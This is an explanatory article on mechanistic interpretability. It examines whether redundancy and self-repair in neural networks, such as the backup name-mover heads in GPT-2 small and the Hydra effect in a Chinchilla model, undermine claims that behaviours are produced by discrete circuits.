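# Redundancy and self-repair in neural networks as evidence against discrete circuits

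## What a circuit explanation claims, and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by what its parts compute and how their results combine into an output. Its usual unit of explanation is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behavior, such as continuing a repeated phrase or picking the right name at the end of a sentence. The standard test of such a claim, similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, is to remove a component and observe what the network can no longer do.

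When this test removes a component that seemed important from a language model, other components often make up much of the loss. Searches for the circuit behind one behavior can also turn up several different candidates, and the circuits researchers settle on reproduce only part of what the full model does. These findings could mean that circuits are not real parts of a network, or only that the parts are hard to isolate.

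### How a transformer adds up its output

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each token to a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP layer, whose many neurons process each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

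The parts combine in an unusually simple way, by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The stream does no processing of its own. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so the final vector at a token position, r, breaks down head by head:

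r = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here c₀ is the token's initial vector, and each of the other terms is the output of one attention head or one MLP layer. To obtain the logit of some next token, the model divides r by a normalization factor s, which measures how large r is, and takes the dot product with a vector u that belongs to that token. Leaving aside a constant, this gives:

logit = (u·c₀ + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ) / s

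McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that this works as long as s keeps its value from the original run, because the logits are then linear in the layer outputs. Each term is the amount that one component adds to the logit by itself, and a researcher can measure it without removing anything.

The sum is exact, but it does not show what would happen if one term were removed. The factor s depends on the whole of r, so removing one component slightly rescales all the other terms. More importantly, a component in layer 9 computes its output from the residual stream at that point, which already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 8. Changing one of those outputs may therefore change the layer 9 term too.

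### From features to circuits

The word "circuit" entered this literature through work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision model called InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron. In one of their examples, a neuron that detects cars is connected to earlier features for windows and wheels by weights that favor windows at the top of the image region and wheels at the bottom.

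Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. Part of the appeal of such small circuits was that claims about them are easy to refute. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. However, these claims cover very little of the model. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behavior into statements about circuits.

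Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. Their main method was to multiply out the model's equation, which turned a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output. They claimed that each path in a one-layer model "can be reasoned about independently". Their best-known circuit needs two layers. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model should continue with C. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C now contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the position of C and copy the token there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this pair of heads as sufficient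 for the behavior in the two-layer model, and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

Work on those larger models has mostly used coarser parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behavior. Barez and colleagues, in their survey, allow nodes to be either features or whole components. They also distinguish circuits for a task, represented by a dataset of prompts, from circuits for one particular prompt. A circuit for a task is therefore a claim about how the model handles that dataset, and the claim may fail on other prompts that look similar to a person.

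### Five separate claims

Someone who offers a discrete circuit explanation may be making up to five claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | A few components do the work | The work is spread thinly, and no small set of components accounts for most of it |
| Independence | A component keeps its role after the removal of another | A component that mattered little before an ablation does the missing work after it |
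| Coverage | The circuit reproduces the behavior | The circuit on its own falls well short of the full model, on average or on particular inputs |
| Uniqueness | No rival circuit does as well | A different circuit passes the same tests with equal scores |
| Composability | Researchers can find the same circuit at work in several tasks and can combine circuits | Tasks with a common step turn out not to share components, or two joined circuits fail at the combined task |

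There is a trade-off between sparsity and coverage. The whole network is a "circuit" with perfect coverage but explains nothing, so a claim of coverage is uninformative without a claim of sparsity, and vice versa. Barez and colleagues observe that in practice a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

Independence still allows for effects that the circuit's own connections predict. In the two-head circuit above, removing the first head also disables the second, which no longer has a trace to find. The connection between the heads predicts this, so it is no objection to the circuit. A change damages the explanation when the circuit diagram gives no reason to expect it, especially if a component outside the diagram takes on a role that it did not have in the intact model.

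Uniqueness matters most to anyone who holds that circuits are real parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count a mechanistic explanation as valid only if it is falsifiable and refers to real entities inside the model. They also describe two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. This differs from redundancy, where a network contains two circuits that do the same job and descriptions of both can be true. Contradictory accounts of one computation cannot both be true, so if both pass the available tests, the tests are too weak to tell a real part from an invented one.

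The hope in *Zoom In* depends on composability. There was some evidence for it in InceptionV1, where detectors for circles and spirals both build on the same curve detectors. Whether circuits for whole tasks in language models compose in this way is a separate empirical question.

### Removing a component, and measuring what follows

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the rest of the model runs as before. The choice of replacement matters. The simplest method, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

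Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An ablated head that normally passes on the name Mary then passes on something name-like, but no particular name. Had they averaged over the original sentences, the ablated heads would have kept the useful information that one of the names occurs twice, because this is true of every sentence in that set.

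Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, so the replacement is a value the component really produces, though a single draw can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero on average, but varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

After any of these interventions, researchers can compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a logit with all other components held fixed, which is the term u·c / s in the sum above. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets the change affect everything downstream. McGrath and colleagues define both as effects in a causal graph, using notation from causal inference. Write Y for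 the logit, Z for the component's output, z′ for its replacement value and M for all the other components. The total effect is the change in Y from its original value after setting Z to z′. The direct effect is the change in Y from its original value after setting Z to z′ and also resetting M to the values it had in the original run.

The two can differ greatly even without redundancy. A head at the end of a circuit, which writes the answer, has a large direct effect, while a head at the start may have almost none and still be indispensable, because its influence runs through later components. Papers also define direct effect slightly differently. Wang and colleagues measure it with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along paths to the logits that bypass other attention heads. MLP layers on those paths still respond, so this measure includes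 a little of what McGrath and colleagues would count as indirect.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. This was partly because of what they named the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated. If later components mostly support earlier ones, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a component removes its own contribution to the logit and may also break later components that depended on its output. But if a later component normally subtracts part of what an earlier one wrote, ablating the earlier one also removes the reason for the subtraction, and the total effect shrinks even though no other component has taken over its function.

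Self-repair is the name for the shortfall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for an attention head as follows, where Δ stands for the change that the ablation causes:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect of the head)

If nothing downstream depends on the head, the logit changes by exactly as much as the head's direct effect does, and self-repair is zero. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which usually adds almost nothing to that logit, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere in the model have offset three fifths of the loss.

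The logit is the sum of all direct effects, so any change in it that does not come from the ablated head, here the 0.3, must come from changes in the direct effects of other components or in the normalization factor. Self-repair therefore measures the net response of the rest of the model. Its definition implies no purpose, although the name suggests one. The same value can result from a component that takes over the ablated head's work or from one that stops subtracting from the logit.

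A negative value can mean either breakage or compensation, depending on the sign of the head's direct effect. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components did worse without the head. But if a head lowers the correct logit in the intact model, compensation gives a negative value. If its direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3.

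### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablating single components tests their importance one at a time. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F for performance on the task, measured as the average amount by which the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the wrong one. F(C) is the model's performance when only the circuit is left intact, and C∖K is the circuit without some set K of its components. They propose three criteria.

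Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone does as well as the model. The gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

This tests coverage directly. F is an average over many prompts, so the gap can be small even when errors on individual prompts are large, if those errors cancel.

Faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete when the model has redundant components. The same paper describes a hypothetical model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and can each produce the behavior alone. Suppose F is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure F(M) = 3 and F(C₁) = 3, a perfect score, despite having missed half of the mechanism.

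Completeness catches the omission. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit and the model should still agree after the researcher removes K from both, so the following gap should be small for all K:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Suppose C₁ is the proposed circuit and K is all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so its performance is 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. This is the largest possible gap. Completeness is therefore the criterion that reveals hidden backups and bears on independence.

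Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, a circuit padded with idle components. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit components such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

K is necessary because of redundancy. In the invented model, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is running, so every component of both circuits would look useless in a simple ablation. If C₂ is removed first, the same ablation lowers performance from 3 to 0. A minimal circuit need not be sparse, since a circuit that includes half the network can pass if every part of it does something.

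Researchers use these terms differently. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is often called faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for the behavior, where "necessary" means that the behavior degrades without it. They use "completeness" for the share of a behavior that the identified components account for, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues mean by faithfulness. Necessity is a strict requirement when a model has backups. In the invented model, C₁ is a real part that the model uses, but it is not necessary because the model works without it.

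The three criteria evaluate a single circuit on a single task, so uniqueness and composability need separate tests. Completeness is also much harder to establish than to define. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose has 26 attention heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. They instead tested random subsets, entire groups of heads with similar functions, and subsets that a greedy search built one component at a time to make the gap as wide as possible.

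## Backup heads in the indirect object identification circuit

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues tested against these criteria is also the best-documented case of components that compensate for one another. It performs indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin (the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's) of 3.56.

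### The circuit step by step

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this. They used path patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the margin, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the early layers. The table lists the seven classes of head they found. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

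| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" |
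| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Varies from head to head |

The model detects the repeated name by two parallel routes. In one, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first and write the first one's position into the residual stream. The other is the two-head mechanism from the toy models, in which previous token heads act first and induction heads second. Here, however, its output points to the first "John" instead of predicting the next token.

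S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last token. There it changes the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head attends to. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

In one test of this account, Wang and colleagues checked whether name movers copy names in general. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through the matrix the head uses to write its output, and looked at the resulting logits. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the prediction and so reduces the loss from confident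 mistakes, while *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains it as part of a more general behavior on ordinary text. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all five heads the same way from the model's weights, without using the task.

The most striking test concerns the S-inhibition heads. Their output contains two signals, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. By replacing it with the same heads' output on altered sentences, Wang and colleagues could reverse either signal, or replace the identity signal with that of a random name. A simple formula predicts the resulting margin with an average error of 7% of the original margin:

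margin ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals reversed, the measured margin was −3.16, so the output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". It seems unlikely that an invented mechanism could give this much control over the output.

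Wang and colleagues also used their account to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, whereas an extra mention of John left the error rate at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

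### The circuit's scores

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all head-position pairs by Wang and colleagues' count. The task also depends on the MLP layers, which the circuit leaves in place. Ablating every MLP layer except the first lowered the margin to −1.1.

With every other head ablated, the circuit's margin was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. In the completeness tests, the circuit and the model still agreed closely after Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of heads or one entire class. But the greedy search found subsets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original margin. These subsets usually combined heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and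 colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

For comparison, they built a naive circuit of 13 heads with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did much worse than the full circuit when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, and about as badly under the greedy search. So half of the published circuit, including all the backups, adds nothing to the match with the intact model. The evidence for including these heads comes from what happens after an ablation.

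### How the backups came to light

Most of the classes contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues suspected they had missed some. To check, they ablated all three name movers at once. The margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads appeared to write most of the answer.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the ablated model. Heads whose direct effect had been slightly positive were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had a weaker negative effect, and the effect of one of them, 10.7, became positive. They labelled as backup name movers the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above a 2% threshold. They call this selection arbitrary but add that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

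In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads already behave much like name movers but with smaller effects, two attend equally to "John" and "Mary" and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

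Rushing and Nanda report that the word "backup" is misleading, because the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text even when nothing has been ablated. The backup heads also began to move names when they were fed the residual stream that the name movers read, skipping everything in between. Rushing and Nanda interpret this to mean that both groups respond to the same cue, but that in this task the name movers come first and their response often removes the cue before the backup heads can read it.

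On this reading, "backup" describes a head's role in one task. Wang and colleagues noted that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads may behave differently across the full range of text but overlap on sentences about Mary and John. Other evidence also suggests that these heads are not specific to the task. On random token sequences that repeat once, most of the name movers and backups favor the correct next token. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, likewise describes part of it as a generic procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

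### Why single ablations miss redundancy

The name movers would have looked far less important to a researcher who relied on ablation alone. The reason is the same as in the hypothetical model with two parallel circuits, and a smaller example puts a number on it. Let two components have outputs a and b, and let the behavior be

y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

This is an OR gate, since y is 1 if either component is on. Ablate a by setting it to 0, and y is still 1 because of b, so the cost is 0. Ablating b alone also costs 0. Ablating both brings y down to 0, at a cost of 1. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

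I(a, b) = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

The whole effect is therefore an interaction, and single ablations measure none of it.

If the components instead add, so that y = a + b, each ablation lowers y by 1, ablating both lowers it by 2, and the interaction is 0. If the behavior needs both components, so that y = min(a, b), ablating either or both lowers y by 1, and the interaction is −1. Redundancy can also be partial. If y = max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.5, removing a lowers y by 0.5, removing b has no effect, and removing both lowers y by 1, so half of the joint effect is an interaction. While a is intact, neither removing b nor changing it slightly affects y, so single ablations and gradient-based methods would both miss b.

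There are too many combinations of heads to solve the problem by testing them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and even triples are too small to reveal a backup that takes over only when all three name movers are removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

One way around this is to fix the set that is suspected of having backups, remove it, and look for components that have become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this idea into a score and tested it on the same circuit. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, for which the intact margin was 2.57. Their measurements show the pattern of the max example in a real model:

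| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the single ablations. Subtracting the two groups' separate losses from the joint loss leaves an interaction of 0.72, a little over half of the joint loss. In a pure OR gate, the interaction would equal the entire joint loss, so the redundancy is substantial but partial.

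The score compares two effects of the same head. Let S be the removed set, here the three name movers, and let u be a candidate head. Write z₀ for the intact model's logits and z with a subscript for the logits after an ablation. Then

effect of u in the intact model: δ(u) = z₀ − z_u

effect of u once S is gone: δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S and u}

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures the size of a change over the whole vocabulary as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head with a large effect after the removal may have had the same effect before it, so the subtraction ensures that the score is high only for heads whose effect has grown.

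Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. In their construction, the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) b] w

where w is some change to the logits that affects the prediction, q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. An irrelevant unit n also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The two units then have the same activation, the same derivative (zero) and the same single-ablation effect (zero), so any score computed from these three quantities must rank them equally. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup now removes w from the logits, and ablating n still does nothing. For values of 0 and 1 the bracket is the same function as max(q, b), so this is the OR gate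 again.

The proof shows only that such a case can exist, for a perfectly dormant backup and for measurements of one unit at a time. The real backups are not perfectly dormant, since they already contribute 0.57 to the margin directly in the intact model. Measuring how dormant they are requires graded interventions, such as the partial swaps of name movers in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). Relations between units can also reveal a backup without any ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, and this ranking found the backups almost as well as the researchers' own score did.

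They also prove that the change in a head's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u), equals the sum of all interactions between u and the non-empty subsets of S. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three involve one name mover, three involve two, and one involves all three. The method measures the sum without computing each term, so it can miss interactions of opposite sign that cancel.

### How well the method finds the backups

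Gong and colleagues tested how well their score separated the eight documented backups from the other 133 candidate heads. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Their score reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard importance score they computed on the intact model. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. A gradient-based method improved from 0.665 to 0.938 when they took the same difference between the two states, so the gain comes from comparing the states rather than from this particular measure of effect.

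The response depends on which heads are missing, since a general disturbance does not produce the same ranking. From 5,000 random triples of heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in output and their depth in the network. Removing these triples instead of the name movers gave an average of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

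Despite the 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups were among the score's top eight heads. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to make a second list of heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little. Three of the five heads on it were documented backups. On this list, Gong and colleagues' score reached 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444.

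They also tested whether the backups compensate for the lost name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the eight documented backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Other heads also responded. Removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52. The combined contribution of the backups then rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, a figure that includes any weakening of the negative name movers. By this measure, the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups provided about half of the compensation.

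For the circuit as a whole, Gong and colleagues used a restricted version of the completeness test. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared the losses. Without backups, the circuit's loss differed from the model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest scores reduced the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented backups, while adding random heads did not help. The simpler ranking without the subtraction reduced it further, to 0.18, although its top eight included only one documented backup. Different additions can therefore narrow the same gap, and searches for rival circuits face this problem on a larger scale. Gong and colleagues prefer their own set because removing it along with the name movers comes closer to the effect of removing the documented backups.

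The evidence from other models is weaker. No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters on repeated random sequences. They removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more chosen by their conditional score, and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads. The chosen heads did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as the random ones. However, heads chosen by ordinary single ablation also did more damage than random ones in every model, and in three models they did more than the heads chosen by the conditional score. The experiment therefore shows that heads whose loss adds to the damage can be found, but not that finding them requires the conditional score. In a separate test that removed four different classes of head in turn, the score correlated only weakly with measured repair,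 with an average correlation of 0.12.

### Whether enlarging the circuit is enough

A defender of circuits can reply that the first account was incomplete. The name movers and the backups are two branches of the same mechanism, so the remedy is to add the backups to the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did. Much of the evidence supports this reply. Particular heads respond, and removing a different set of equally important heads does not produce a response specific to them. A circuit diagram can also legitimately include an OR gate. Such a diagram predicts that removing either branch will reduce performance only slightly but removing both will reduce it a lot, so the backups' response no longer counts against independence.

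Rushing and Nanda also argue that self-repair is less of a problem when circuit analysis only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial self-repair will not hide them. The exception they make is for narrow sets of prompts, where the repair may be nearly complete. Indirect object identification appears to be such a case, since removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%.

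Nobody has shown when to stop adding heads to the circuit. The 26-head circuit already includes the backups, and the greedy search still found gaps almost as large as the whole margin. Heads count as backups only above a 2% threshold, and about half of the compensation comes from heads below it. Each addition also makes the circuit less sparse. The full circuit is twice the size of the naive one, reproduces the intact model no better, and fails the hardest completeness test by a similar amount.

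Which parts seem to be missing also depends on what the researcher removes. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how responsibility shifts when its circuit is disrupted. This takes much more work than drawing one subgraph, because the number of possible disruptions grows exponentially with the number of components. The result could still be a discrete circuit if the same small group of heads took over in nearly every case. The eleven name movers and backups listed so far are not yet such a group, because about half of the margin remained when Gong and colleagues removed them all. That half must come from components that the diagram does not label as name movers of any kind.

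## Removing layers and heads across models and ordinary text

Indirect object identification is one narrow task, and the evidence from it comes mostly from one small model, GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout. Compensation might be peculiar to that setting. To find out how general it is, researchers have removed heads and whole layers from other networks and tested them on factual prompts and ordinary text. The earliest of these experiments predate the study of circuits in language models.

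### What deletion alone can show

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to the signal it received, much as transformer layers add theirs to the residual stream. If y₀ is the input and fᵢ is the function that block i computes, then

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

At each block, information can pass through fᵢ or skip it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes the half that run through it. A network without skip connections, like the older image classifier VGG, has only one path at the level of layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

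Experiments by Veit and colleagues matched this picture. They trained both kinds of network on small photographs, then deleted parts without retraining. Deleting any single layer reduced a 15-layer VGG network's accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, in which case accuracy fell slightly. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, fewer than one in a thousand, yet the network misclassified only about a fifth of the images. Error again rose smoothly when the researchers shuffled blocks into an order the network had never used. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

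The number 2ⁿ overstates the redundancy, however. All the paths run through the same 54 blocks, and they do not make separate contributions to the output. With two blocks,

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The last term covers two paths, one through the first block and one around it, and it cannot be split into a part for each because f₂ is nonlinear. Most paths also matter little in training. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. More than 95% of all paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but paths longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The number of paths explains why deleting a block need not break the network, but it does not show that the network contains many complete mechanisms for the same job.

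Transformers tolerate similar losses. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from an English-to-French translation model and from a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The part of the translation model that reads the English sentence has 96 heads. When they removed these one at a time, only eight of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. One head was enough in most layers of both models, which normally have 12 or 16 per layer. The main exception was the last layer in which the French side attends to the English side. Reducing that layer to its best head lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of agreement with human translations, by 13.6 points from about 36.

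Removing several heads together can hurt performance even when removing any one of them does not. Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those they estimated to matter least, and could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Backup heads would produce this pattern, but so would many contributions that add up, each too small for a significance test to detect.

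The differences in importance between heads seem to hold across datasets. The heads whose removal did the most harm on one dataset tended to be the same ones on a second dataset from another domain. The differences also grow during training. After one or two passes through the training data, a smaller German-to-English model's quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and still keep 85–90% of its score.

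In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) altered whole layers rather than heads, either deleting one layer or swapping two neighboring ones. They tested four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of ordinary text.

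The models were far more sensitive to changes in their first and last layers than in their middle ones. Removing the first layer made a model extremely uncertain about every next token, and the Pythia models also failed when their last two layers were swapped. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters. GPT-2 withstood the changes better than Pythia. The reason may be dropout or GPT-2's smaller number of parameters per layer, but Lad and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

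They suspect that the later layers work like an ensemble. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Classifiers that used a group of neurons did better than any that used one neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is consistent with many neurons doing overlapping work, but classifiers usually improve with more inputs, so it is weak evidence that one neuron could replace another.

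All these studies measured only total effects. To distinguish an idle head from one whose removal other components compensated for, researchers would need to compare total effects with direct effects.

### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for every layer of their 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which has 32 layers and was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as what sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). For each prompt, they took the next token to which the model gave the highest probability and recorded how much each attention and MLP layer added to that token's logit. They then resample-ablated one layer at a time and recorded the contributions again.

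In one example, ablating attention layer 18, which had a large direct effect, made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This increase is the Hydra effect. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout, which the discoverers of the backup heads had suspected was the cause.

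McGrath and colleagues called these examples anecdotal and went on to measure the response to every possible layer ablation. They add up the changes in the direct effects (DE) of everything downstream. After an ablation of attention layer m, the compensatory effect is

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l) for l > m, plus Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l) for l ≥ m

Here ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at m because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number.

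For each layer, they then fitted a straight line that predicts CE from the ablated layer's direct effect across the prompts. The slope estimates the share of the loss that later layers restore. The variance explained measures how closely the amount restored follows the loss from one prompt to the next. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the slope would be 0.1 but the variance explained would be 100%.

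The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so these ablations still did net damage. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Variance explained peaked at 92% at layer 23. Losses and responses were poorly correlated in the early layers because these layers have almost no direct effect to replace, even though ablating them changes the output greatly. The last layers have few layers after them to respond.

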